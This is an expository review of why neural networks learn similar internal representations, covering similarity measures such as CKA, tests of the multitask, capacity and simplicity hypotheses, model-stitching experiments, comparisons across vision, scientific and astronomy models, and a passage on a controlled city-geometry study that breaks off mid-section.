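# Task generality, model capacity and simplicity bias as causes of shared representations in neural networks

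## The three proposed pressures and how each could be tested

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through layers of simple numerical units. A training procedure determines its internal workings by starting from random connection strengths, called weights, and adjusting them until the outputs are good. Researchers often find that networks with different starting weights, designs or training data represent the same inputs in similar ways, even though they could have ended up working quite differently inside.

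In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) collected earlier evidence of this similarity, added new measurements, and argued that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data. They proposed three causes: networks now solve more tasks, they have grown larger, and training favours simple solutions. One can accept any of these causes without accepting the claim about reality. Much of the literature calls the similarity "alignment", but "representational similarity" is less ambiguous, because in AI safety "alignment" means that a system's goals agree with human intentions.

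### Measuring similarity

A representation is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) of internal activations that a network assigns to an input at a given layer. Comparing two networks' vectors number by number makes little sense, because the seventh unit of one network has no special relation to the seventh unit of the other, and the layers may differ in width, the number of units they contain. Researchers usually compare relations among inputs instead. For inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a representation $f$, the kernel is the table of inner products

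$$K_{ij} = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle .$$

The table has $n$ rows and $n$ columns regardless of the layer's width, so any two networks given the same inputs produce tables of the same shape.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a score for the agreement of two whole kernels $K$ and $K'$. Let $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}$, the matrix that subtracts averages from rows and columns. Then

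$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,K') = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHK'H)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(K'HK'H)}} .$$

The score ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or multiplying it by a constant does not change the score, but stretching it in one direction does.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses less of the kernel. For each input $i$, let $S(i)$ be the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours in one representation and $S'(i)$ the corresponding set in the other. The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

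$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S(i)\cap S'(i)|}{k} .$$

Huh and colleagues chose this score, reasoning that the exact degree of similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The argument is sensible, but they made the choice after CKA had shown only a very weak trend.

Both scores are above zero even for unrelated representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the chance level of the mutual nearest-neighbour score is $k/(n-1)$ regardless of width, while that of CKA grows roughly as width divided by the number of inputs. Wider networks can therefore get higher CKA scores without having more similar representations. Depth has a similar effect, because many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have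 more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best score expected by chance.

Their remedy is to shuffle the pairing of inputs many times, recompute the score each time, and treat roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero. If a study reports the maximum score over layers, the same maximum is computed for each shuffle. In the 2024 paper's comparison of language and vision models, this calibration cut the correlation between linear CKA and language-model capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but left the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, their representations increasingly matched those of the vision models in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Calibration can even change the sign of a trend. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports one in the LLaMA-1 family of language models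 that went from 0.68 to −0.85. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions against reading the contrast between the two kinds of measure as simply one between local and global structure, since they also differ in what they compare.

It is less clear what counts as a high score. The language and vision models reached about 0.16 on the mutual nearest-neighbour score. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, chance is about 0.01 for a single pair of layers and somewhat higher for the best of many pairs. The models therefore scored well above chance but far below the maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap below 1 is due to noise or real differences.

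Calibration by shuffling also does not rule out a rival explanation, that networks of the same design may treat inputs alike before they have learned anything. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights), untrained models had a CKA of 0.864 with each other and trained models had 0.612, so training had made them less similar. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) found similarity close to zero among untrained models using a different measure. The estimated contribution of architecture therefore depends on the measure, and each experiment needs its own untrained baseline.

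### Three parts of one training problem

Training looks for a function $f$ that does well on the data, usually with some penalty for undesirable solutions:

$$f^{*} = \underset{f \in \mathcal{F}}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f,x)\big] + \mathcal{R}(f) .$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of functions the network can compute, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which measures error on an input, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the regulariser, or penalty. Huh and colleagues proposed one hypothesis about each.

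The multitask scaling hypothesis concerns the loss and the data. Fewer representations work for $N$ tasks than for $M < N$ tasks, so the range of possible solutions should shrink as models solve more tasks at once. Cao and Yamins had earlier proposed much the same idea under the name "contravariance principle". "Task" has a broad meaning here, since each training example also constrains the network, and predicting the next word of arbitrary text amounts to a large collection of tasks.

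The capacity hypothesis concerns $\mathcal{F}$: "Bigger models are more likely to converge to a shared representation than smaller models." If a globally optimal representation exists, two small networks may both be unable to reach it and settle on different approximations. Larger networks, given enough data, are more likely to be able to reach it, and so to converge on it even if their architectures differ.

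Under the simplicity bias hypothesis, which concerns $\mathcal{R}$, deep networks tend to find simple fits to the data, and this tendency strengthens as they grow. Larger models should therefore end up in a smaller region of solutions. Some of the bias may come from explicit penalties such as weight decay, which discourages large weights. Some may be implicit in how networks learn, in which case it has no term in the formula and is harder to switch off in an experiment.

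### Eight objects, three properties

A small example makes the three arguments exact. It has eight objects, one for each combination of three yes/no properties (red, round and heavy). A representation here is a way of grouping the objects. Objects in the same group receive the same vector, so later layers cannot tell them apart. Each task is to report one property, and a grouping is competent for a task if no group mixes objects that need different answers.

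There are 4,140 ways to group eight objects. If the task is to report colour, red objects must not share a group with the others. The four red objects can be grouped in 15 ways and so can the other four, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 competent groupings. If the network must also report shape, only objects that match in both colour and shape can share a group. There are four such pairs, and each can be kept together or split, so 2⁴ = 16 groupings remain. Adding weight leaves only the grouping in which every object has its own group. If each network picked at random among the competent groupings, two networks would pick the same one 1 time in 225 with one task, 1 time in 16 with two, and always with three.

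Capacity enters as a cap on the number of groups that a network can form.

| Tasks | At most 3 groups | At most 4 groups | At most 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,094 | 2,795 | 4,140 |
| Colour | 15 | 76 | 225 |
| Colour and shape | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Colour, shape and weight | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The counts down each column illustrate the multitask argument, but only because each new task requires something new. If the third task had been to report whether an object is red or round but not both, the count would have stayed at 16, because a network that separates colour and shape already has the information it needs. The number of tasks is therefore a poor measure of how much they constrain the network. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) draws a compatible conclusion from a theorem, that convergence depends on whether the tasks together span the properties underlying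 the data.

Comparing capacities within a row gives less support to the capacity argument. With colour and shape as the tasks, a network limited to three groups fails, one limited to four has a single solution, and one allowed eight has sixteen. Extra capacity first made the tasks solvable, then increased the number of solutions. The argument does hold in the bottom row, where the only solution requires all eight groups. It therefore depends on there being a unique optimum, which capacity does not provide. Either the tasks must allow only one optimum, or something else must determine which of the equally good solutions the network learns.

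A preference for simplicity could break the tie among the sixteen groupings by selecting the one with the fewest groups, which keeps all four pairs together. But a preference for the most groups would also select a single grouping. Any strict preference that networks share will make them converge, so convergence alone is not evidence that the preference is for simplicity. Testing for simplicity requires a separate measure of how simple the solutions are.

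The example also leaves out geometry, because a grouping determines what information a representation keeps but not the distances between objects. Suppose two networks both solve all three tasks and keep all eight objects apart. One places them at the corners of a cube centred on zero, and the other at the corners of a box ten times as long in the colour direction. Their CKA is 102/(√3 × √10,002), or about 0.59. With $k = 3$, each object's nearest neighbours in the cube are the three objects that differ from it in one property. In the box, they are the objects of the same colour that differ in shape, weight or both. Two of the three neighbours are therefore the same, which gives a mutual nearest-neighbour score of 0.67, compared with a chance level of 3/7, or 0.43. The kernels can therefore differ even when the tasks allow only one grouping. Experiments are needed to test whether narrowing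 the set of solutions also makes the geometry more similar.

### Varying one thing at a time

Any such experiment needs several networks per condition, each trained with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The similarity between networks that differ only in seed is the natural baseline. If two networks of the same design have a similarity score of 0.6, a score of 0.6 between networks of different designs is little evidence that the design affects their representations.

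An experimenter can test the multitask scaling hypothesis by varying the set of tasks while keeping the inputs, number of training examples, architecture and regularisation the same. The networks must solve their tasks, because the hypothesis only covers networks that do. A control group trained on redundant tasks would show whether the number of tasks or their content matters. If networks that solve many independent tasks were no more similar across random seeds than networks that solve one, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

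The capacity hypothesis can be tested by varying width or depth while holding tasks, data and objective constant and training each network until it stops improving. Calibrated similarity that stays flat or falls as networks grow would count against the hypothesis. Kornblith and colleagues reported in 2019 that wider networks learn more similar representations, but raw CKA was later found to rise with width alone, so such results must be corrected for this effect before they can support the hypothesis. A rising trend after correction would still be ambiguous, because the simplicity bias hypothesis predicts it too.

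To separate the effects of simplicity bias from those of capacity, an experiment has to vary regularisation at a fixed network size, and ideally test several strengths of regularisation at each of several sizes. The experimenter also has to define "simple" in advance (fewer active units, smaller weights, a shorter description) and measure it. It would count against the simplicity hypothesis if larger networks were no simpler than smaller ones that fit the data equally well, if stronger regularisation left the representations of networks trained from different seeds as different as before, or if several different solutions were equally simple.

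Ordinary families of models can't separate the three pressures, because the larger models are usually also trained on more data. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical case. Google trained the version with 1 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the 4-billion version on 4 trillion, the 12-billion version on 12 trillion and the 27-billion version on 14 trillion. More text means more constraints, which is the multitask pressure. More parameters mean more capacity and, if the simplicity bias hypothesis is right, a stronger bias as well. All four models also learned by distillation, that is, by imitating the output probabilities of a teacher network, which is another possible source of resemblance. If the 27-billion model proved more similar to some outside model than the 1-billion one, any of these differences could be responsible.

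Models collected from many developers differ in even more ways at once. The 78 vision models in the 2024 paper, for example, differ in architecture, objective and dataset. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared vision models and found that the training objective mattered more than architecture or size in determining whether similarity measured on one set of images carried over to another.

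*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) uses a cleaner design that separates the effects of model size and training data. The team trained versions of one vision model, DINOv3, from scratch. Four versions, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, were trained on the same 1.7 billion images for the same number of steps. Three more had 300 million parameters each and differed only in whether their 10 million images were everyday photographs, microscope pictures of cells or satellite views. When the team compared the networks with recordings of human brain activity, the score rose slightly with size, from 0.096 to 0.107. This comparison provides little direct evidence about convergence between networks, and the design cannot separate the effect of capacity from that of simplicity bias.

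Shared data is the hardest confound to remove. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* concedes that today's large models cannot be trained on completely independent data, and that how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared structure in the world remains an open question. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) add that the common structure might come from the algorithms that produce the vectors, or from all the data originating under human conditions on Earth. Small networks in artificial worlds can therefore be more informative about causes than large commercial models, because the experimenter knows and controls all of the network's input, although these setups are less realistic.

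### Outputs, representations and mechanisms

Networks can converge in their outputs, in how they represent inputs, or in the steps they use to compute an answer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that similar outputs can come from different representations, and that seemingly similar representations can produce different outputs.

The cube and the box illustrate both halves. If a network stretches a layer's activations tenfold in the colour direction and its next layer shrinks that direction tenfold, every output stays the same. More generally, Kornblith and colleagues note that the following weights can undo any invertible linear transformation of a layer. So the two networks can compute the same function even though the CKA between their layers is 0.59. Flattening the long box until heavy and light objects coincide removes all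 information about weight, so the representation can no longer support the weight task. Its CKA with the original box is still above 0.9999, because the colour direction dominates both kernels.

The three hypotheses are about representations. An experiment in which larger networks come to give the same outputs is relevant to the capacity hypothesis, but confirming the hypothesis also requires measuring the representations inside the networks.

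A separate difficulty is that networks with the same behavior may use different mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, trained to report whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. It replaced the activations of a chosen set of units with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed to match. It defined the circuit as the smallest set for which this worked more than 90% of the time. All 30 networks were perfectly accurate, but the circuit had two units in ten of them, three in nineteen and four in one. Some of that variation may come from the 90% cut-off, since a set can cross it during training and change the circuit's size without any change in accuracy.

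Whether two networks share a circuit does not settle whether they share an algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work on modular addition (sums that wrap around, as hours do on a clock face) in which small changes to settings and initial weights led networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms, called Clock and Pizza. On a related family of tasks, other researchers found the same algorithm throughout, but with representations that differed between random seeds. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such networks can share a high-level structure even where their lower-level mechanisms differ. If so, whether two networks count as using the same algorithm depends on how abstractly one describes the computation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves,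 under its own definitions, that representational similarity can be informative about whether two networks share an interpretation, but a high CKA or nearest-neighbour score alone does not establish that they do.

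## Do all competent models represent data alike? Stitched networks and collections of trained models

The idea that successful networks resemble one another predates the three proposed explanations for it. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, described two extreme possible outcomes of training. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces different representations, so even two networks with the same data, architecture and task are internally incompatible. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after the opening line of Tolstoy's novel that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

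They drew two predictions from the Anna Karenina scenario. The first, "all roads lead to Rome", is that a successful network's early layers can replace another's with little loss of performance, even if the two networks differ in initial weights, architecture or objective. The second, "more is better", is that early layers from a network with more data, more units or longer training will improve a weaker network. This is a stronger claim, because the better network might have learned features that the weaker network's later layers cannot use.

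### Joining two networks

The method for testing both predictions is stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015. It joins the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver. The experimenter freezes the weights of both, keeps the receiver's layers after some depth $\ell$, and puts a small trainable layer $s$ between the two parts. If $r(x)$ is the sender's representation of an input $x$ and $A_{>\ell}$ is the remaining part of the receiver $A$, the stitched network computes $A_{>\ell}(s(r(x)))$. The experimenter trains only $s$, on the ordinary training data for the task. The stitching penalty $P$ is the lowest loss that any permitted stitching layer can achieve, minus the receiver's own loss:

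$$P = \min_{s}\; \mathrm{loss}\big[A_{>\ell}(s(r(x)))\big] - \mathrm{loss}\big[A(x)\big] .$$

A penalty of zero means the receiver performs as well with the sender's layers as it did with its own, and a negative penalty means it performs better. Bansal and colleagues measured the penalty in test error, so a penalty of 3% means three more mistakes per hundred test images.

The stitching layer must be too weak to solve the task on its own. For most image networks they used a 1×1 convolution, which takes weighted sums of the sender's activations at each position in the image and cannot move information between positions. As a check, they stitched untrained senders to trained receivers, and the penalty was high at later layers but low at the first few. A low penalty in the first few layers is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

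Some differences that lower CKA do not affect stitching. In the earlier example of the cube and the box, a linear stitching layer can undo the stretching, so a network built for the cube could use the box without penalty. Stitching can also work in one direction and fail in the other. Suppose a receiver outputs only colour and shape, and places the eight objects at the four corners of a square, two to a corner. The cube can replace the square without penalty, because the stitching layer can drop the weight coordinate, but the square cannot replace the cube in a network that outputs weight, because it contains no information about weight. A low penalty therefore shows that a simple layer can extract what the receiver needs from the sender's representation, but not that the two representations contain the same information.

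### Stitching across seeds, objectives, data and widths

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and residual networks (ResNets), which are convolutional networks with shortcuts that carry activations past some layers. Bansal and colleagues compared stitching with CKA.

| Difference between the networks | Effect of stitching | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Error rises by up to 3% | Varies, can be 0 |
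| Supervised or self-supervised objective | Error rises by up to 5% | 0.35 to 0.9 |
| Amount of training data | Layers from the network with more data reduce error | Can be 0 |
| Width | Layers from the wider network reduce error | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The comparison across seeds covered residual networks of several widths and depths, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Each pair of networks had the same architecture and could be stitched at every layer. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave similar results.

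A supervised network learns from labelled images, whereas a self-supervised one learns from unlabelled images, for example by giving altered copies of the same picture similar representations. On CIFAR-10, stitching a supervised network to a self-supervised one reduced accuracy about as much as stitching together two supervised networks trained with different seeds. However, CKA similarity was lower between the supervised and self-supervised networks than between two supervised ones. The stitching result suggests that the additional differences lie mostly in directions that do not matter for classification.

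To test the "more is better" prediction, they trained networks on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images and stitched their early layers into the network trained on 10,000. Layers from the 25,000-image network improved it. Layers from the 5,000-image network made little difference when the stitch was near the input, but hurt performance more as the stitch moved into the middle layers. Early layers from wider networks also improved narrower networks, but layers from narrow networks did not improve wide ones.

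In another experiment, researchers trained a network on a narrower task, classifying CIFAR-10 images as either animals or objects, and stitched its layers into a standard ten-class network. The first half of its layers worked as well as the ten-class network's own. The multitask scaling hypothesis gives little reason to expect this, because a two-class task rules out far fewer representations than a ten-class task. The shared images and architecture may have constrained the early layers, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because a network trained on the same images with entirely random labels did not match as well.

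These results count against the snowflakes scenario, at least for image classifiers with the same architecture. They give less support to any of the three causes. The capacity hypothesis predicts that two wide networks will resemble each other more than two narrow ones do, and the multitask hypothesis predicts that two networks trained on a lot of data will resemble each other more than two trained on little. Stitching a wide network into a narrow one tests neither prediction, because it shows which network has better layers, not which pair is more alike.

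In independent work at about the same time, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) made the right comparison for width in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. They stitched together pairs of equally wide networks with different seeds, and the stitched networks came closer to the receiver's accuracy as width increased. The capacity hypothesis predicts this, but the larger stitching layer is a simpler possible explanation. Doubling the number of channels in both networks quadruples the number of weights in that layer, which makes a workable connection easier to find.

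### High accuracy without a match

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, raised a more basic doubt about whether a stitched network's accuracy measures similarity. They trained 16 small residual networks with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10, each to above 90% accuracy, and stitched all 256 ordered pairs. They joined every block of layers in the sender to every block in the receiver, whereas earlier experiments had joined layers at the same depth. The team expected high accuracy only between blocks at similar depths.

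A late layer of the sender worked well in place of nearly any receiver layer that was proportionally earlier in its own network. Untrained networks mostly gave low accuracy, so the stitching layer had not simply learned the task. High accuracy after stitching therefore does not require matching representations, unless early and late layers represent images in the same way, which few researchers believe.

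They considered two explanations. Some networks may keep most of an image's detail through to their late layers, so a stitching layer could recover what an early layer normally provides. Alternatively, the stitching layer may "hack" the receiver by giving it an artificial representation that leads to the right answer without resembling its usual input. A late layer's output nearly determines which of the ten classes an image belongs to, and the stitching layer may only need to pass that on, perhaps as something like an average horse or an average truck.

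To test the second explanation, Hernandez and colleagues trained other stitching layers to reproduce the receiver's normal activations as closely as possible. If hacking were happening, the layers trained for accuracy should have produced activations much further from the normal ones than these layers did. The activations were usually further away, but by less than expected and not consistently, so the test was inconclusive. They also note that their results do not contradict the earlier experiments, which joined layers only at corresponding depths. But if stitching can give high accuracy without a match between layers at different depths, high accuracy alone cannot establish a match at the same depth.

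The experiments of Csiszárik and colleagues provide a partial answer, although they predate the objection. Besides training stitching layers for accuracy, they fitted some directly to the activations. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' activations for the same inputs, direct matching finds the matrix

$$M^{*} = \underset{M}{\arg\min}\; \lVert XM - Y \rVert_F ,$$

which minimises the total squared difference between the transformed activations and the ones the receiver expects. The fit uses neither the labels nor the receiver's later layers, so it cannot learn to exploit them. Direct matching worked fairly well at almost every layer of a ten-layer network and at several layers of a 20-layer residual network. At those layers the two networks' representations really are similar up to a linear transformation, and there is no need to suppose that the stitching layer is hacking the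 receiver.

At other layers, direct matching failed badly while training for accuracy succeeded. The hacking explanation remains possible there, but the failure of direct matching does not prove it, because least squares gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and these may not be the ones that matter for the decision.

They also showed that a receiving network can remain accurate when given an unfamiliar representation. They stitched a trained network to itself with a layer that initially changed nothing, then trained that layer to lower the CKA between the original and transformed activations while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy, whereas ordinary stitched residual networks had an average CKA of 0.92. Stitching is therefore better evidence that one network can use another's representation than that their representations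 are the same.

### Seventy-eight vision models

Stitching requires training a new layer for each comparison. Similarity scores take less compute, so it is practical to use them on large collections of models that other researchers have trained. Huh and colleagues used them to compare 78 vision models.

Huh and colleagues measured competence on 19 image-classification tasks from the VTAB benchmark, which covers everyday photographs, specialised images and structured scenes. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the model's frozen representation and counted the task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score in the collection. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and averaged the mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, using ten neighbours and 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more tasks were more similar to one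 another, while weak models varied more. They concluded that strong models represent data in similar ways and that weak models are weak in different ways.

The make-up of the collection complicates this conclusion.

| Architecture | Models | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, from tiny to giant | 17 | Several objectives, including classification, reconstruction of hidden image parts and matching images to text |
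| ResNet-50 | 11 | Contrastive learning on ImageNet, on Places-365 or on one of nine synthetic image sets |
| ResNet-18 | 49 | Contrastive learning on ImageNet-100, on Places-365 or on one of 47 realistic and synthetic image sets |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | None (random weights) |

Contrastive learning is a self-supervised method that trains a network to represent related images similarly and other images differently. Sixty of the 78 models used it, and most of these differed mainly in their training images. Models trained on synthetic patterns would probably do worse on the benchmark and also differ from one another because they saw different patterns. Models trained on photographs would probably do better and agree on the photographs used to measure similarity.

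Similar training data could produce the whole trend without any effect of task breadth. In an invented example, ten models trained on photographs each solve 15 tasks and have an average similarity of 0.5, while ten models trained on different synthetic datasets each solve five tasks and have an average similarity of 0.1. The models that solve more tasks are more similar, but only because their training data was similar. Grouping models by competence does not rule out such a case.

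The number of benchmark tasks a model solves is also different from the number of tasks in the multitask hypothesis, which is about tasks that constrain a network during training. The models were tested on the benchmark tasks after training, so the number solved is a result of training, and anything that improves training can raise it.

### Models of molecules, materials and proteins

Photographs and captions reflect what people chose to record and describe. Scientific models allow a test on different data, for which physics provides a common target. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take as input text strings that encode a molecule's structure, some take the 3D positions of atoms, and others take protein sequences or ordinary language.

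Their main score was a version of CKA restricted to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both representations. On small molecules, models that read strings resembled models that read atomic positions more closely than language models had resembled vision models in the 2024 study. This is less surprising because, as they point out, the molecules in this set stay close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a string that describes the bonds carries most of the information in the atomic positions. The similarity between protein models that read sequences and those that read structures was nearly twice that of the best matches across input types for small molecules.

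To relate similarity to competence, they compared models that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms with the most accurate one, Meta's UMA Medium. On materials like those most of the models had trained on, models with lower error were more similar to UMA Medium. Weak models differed from one another as well as from UMA Medium, as in the Anna Karenina scenario.

This pattern is hard to attribute to one cause. UMA Medium has 1.4 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as the next largest energy-predicting model in the comparison, and was trained on five datasets. A model could resemble it because of high capacity, broad data or overlapping training examples. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because on small molecules the most accurate model, from the Orb V3 family, had only about 25 million parameters, and more accurate models again tended to resemble it. Models from the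 same family also had similar representations across a range of sizes.

MACE-OFF did not fit the trend, because it performed well on the small-molecule set but had low similarity to the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it had settled on a local optimum, a solution that works well for those molecules but less well beyond them, and point out that Orb V3 does much better on a more varied chemical benchmark. The multitask hypothesis is compatible with this, since a model that is competent at fewer tasks should have more solutions open to it. But MACE-OFF also trained on small molecules, while most of the models it was compared with trained on materials, and it is much smaller than they are. Its narrow competence, training data and size could all have contributed to its low similarity.

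The relation between competence and similarity changed far from the training data. Most of the energy-predicting models had been trained on materials, and they performed poorly on the large and varied molecules of another dataset, OMol25. Yet nearly all of them represented almost the same information about these molecules. Their representations had collapsed, leaving out much of what distinguishes one molecule from another.

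Models' representations were more similar on the familiar materials when compared by near neighbours, but more similar on the unfamiliar molecules by two measures that use the whole representation. Models trained on the same data resembled one another most on familiar materials, even across architectures, whereas on unfamiliar molecules models grouped by architecture. High similarity can therefore reflect a shared limitation as well as shared knowledge.

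### Galaxies and training objectives

Astronomy provides images that few models have trained on. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) applied eleven families of models, with roughly 10 million to 10 billion parameters, to observations of galaxies. Only two of the families were built for astronomy. The researchers used linear regression on the frozen representations to predict each galaxy's mass, its rate of star formation relative to that mass, and its redshift, which indicates distance. Larger models tended to predict better, with a rank correlation between size and accuracy of 0.51 for images from the James Webb Space Telescope and 0.59 for images from a ground-based telescope. The trend remained after the researchers allowed for differences between families.

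Using scores corrected for chance, they found that models with better predictions shared more nearest neighbours but did not have higher CKA. Shared astronomical training data is unlikely to explain this, because most of the models had not been trained on galaxies, but shared training on everyday photographs might.

Two model families did not follow the trend, and both bear on the capacity hypothesis. DINOv3 models learn by imitating a fixed teacher network. Greater capacity made them more similar to that teacher but less similar to the average of the other models. In PaliGemma, which combines a vision network with a language network, enlarging the language network while keeping the vision network fixed did not improve the predictions. A model's total number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of its capacity to represent images.

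*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that the training objective also matters among ordinary vision models. The researchers compared 64 models on 23 image sets, calculating linear CKA for every pair of models on each set and then correlating the scores between sets. The average correlation was 0.76, so pairs that were relatively similar on one set tended to be relatively similar on another, though with considerable variation.

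This correlation measures whether a pattern of similarities carries over to new images, and it can be high even when the similarities are low. Self-supervised models had the most consistent patterns, while models trained to match images with text were the most similar to one another. When the researchers mapped the models by similarity, those with the same training objective tended to cluster, while architecture and size produced no obvious clusters. Of the three, objective best predicts similarity in this collection, but it is confounded with training data, because only image–text models had trained on the largest datasets and every model trained on ImageNet-21k was supervised.

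The same study tested whether competent models have similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of models were both accurate and dissimilar. On sets confined to one kind of object, such as flowers or pets, there were no such pairs, and models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. The researchers suggest that varied photographs contain more contextual clues, so several strategies can succeed, while telling closely related flowers apart requires particular features. If so, a broader test does not necessarily leave fewer good solutions. The study does not directly test the multitask hypothesis, because the models had not trained on most of these sets. Linear CKA may also have missed agreement about nearest neighbours.

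### From competence to similarity, and from similarity to a cause

Not all competent models represent data alike. Some pairs of accurate ImageNet models have dissimilar representations, and MACE-OFF is accurate on small molecules but does not resemble its strongest competitors. One can also construct networks with identical outputs and different internals, so competence does not logically guarantee similarity. A weaker claim fits the evidence better, which is that among the models people actually train, competent ones tend to be more similar on familiar kinds of input, especially in their nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to models that do well on many tasks, and accept that specialised systems may find their own shortcuts.

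Even a strong tendency of this kind would not identify its cause, because the multitask, capacity and simplicity hypotheses all predict it. Suppose that similarity rises by $a$ with each doubling of training data and by $b$ with each doubling of parameters. If the data in a collection doubles $p$ times for each doubling of parameters, a plot of similarity against size has a slope of

$$b + pa .$$

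In the Gemma 3 family described earlier, the largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest and was trained on seven times as much text, so $p$ is about 0.6. Similarity would then rise with size even if capacity had no effect ($b = 0$). Statistical adjustment can separate the effects of capacity and data only if the collection also includes large models trained on little data and small models trained on a lot. Developers rarely produce such models because they waste resources.

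Competent models could also be alike partly because developers build them in similar ways. Successful developers copy one another's architectures, datasets and training methods, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences and the available hardware may push models towards the same solutions.

Simplicity is the hardest of the three to assess from these collections. Edamadaka and colleagues estimated the closest thing to a measure of it, intrinsic dimension, which is the smallest number of variables needed to describe a model's representations. It was about 5 for small molecules and about 10 for the more varied materials, and it varied fairly little between models. But models can need a similar number of dimensions without using the same ones. The differences they report between models corresponded to architecture, with models designed to ignore an object's rotation needing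 fewer dimensions than the others.

A few comparisons within the collections come closer to an experiment. Two versions of the materials model eSEN each have about 30 million parameters but were trained on different data. The version trained on OMat24 was more similar to models of another architecture trained on OMat24 than to the other eSEN. Here the data mattered more than the architecture, but the comparison does not show whether sharing data made the models similar by imposing more constraints on them or just the same ones.

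The Orb V3 models provide a similar comparison for regularisation. Their architecture does not build in the rule that rotating a material leaves its energy unchanged, but some versions were trained with a penalty that encourages it. Those versions had representations similar to those of models with the rule built in, while versions without the penalty did not, despite being almost the same size. The two kinds of version also calculate forces differently, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference. If it does, a shared preference can give different architectures similar representations, but the preference here was for a known physical symmetry that the developers chose, not for simplicity in general.

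## Task breadth in a controlled world: seven geometric tasks on the same cities

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) studied task breadth by training small networks of the same design on an artificial world and choosing which tasks each one learned. This avoids most of the confounds in collections of existing models.

### One map, seven kinds of question

The set-up separates the world, the data and the model. The world is a list of 5,075 real cities, each with a position on a flat map. The data are questions about those positions, with answers. The model is a six-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, which learns to predict each line of data one character at a time.

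A typical line is `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`, which gives the distance between two cities in tenths of a degree. The network never receives coordinates, and the numbers in the city names are random, so they contain no information about location. If a city's location can be read from the network's activations, the network must have learned it from the answers.

| Task | Question | Arrangement of cities after training on this task alone | Changes to the map that leave all answers the same |
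|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Threads | Slide, turn, mirror |
| Perimeter | How long is the outline through several cities? | Sheet | Slide, turn, mirror |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | Sheet | Slide, turn, mirror, resize |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Separate clusters | Slide, resize |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Arcs | Slide, turn, mirror, stretch one way and squash the other to match |
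| Inside | Does a city lie within the area enclosed by others? | Diffuse cloud | Slide, turn, mirror, resize, stretch, shear |
| Crossing | Do two line segments cross? | None, because training failed | Slide, turn, mirror, resize, stretch, shear |

Park took each city's representation from the fifth layer and plotted the representations along the directions in which they varied most. The third column of the table describes the results, which were broadly consistent across seeds. A linear regression could recover the coordinates accurately from every network except the one trained on crossing. The other networks therefore all contained the map, but they differed in how prominent it was and what else they represented.

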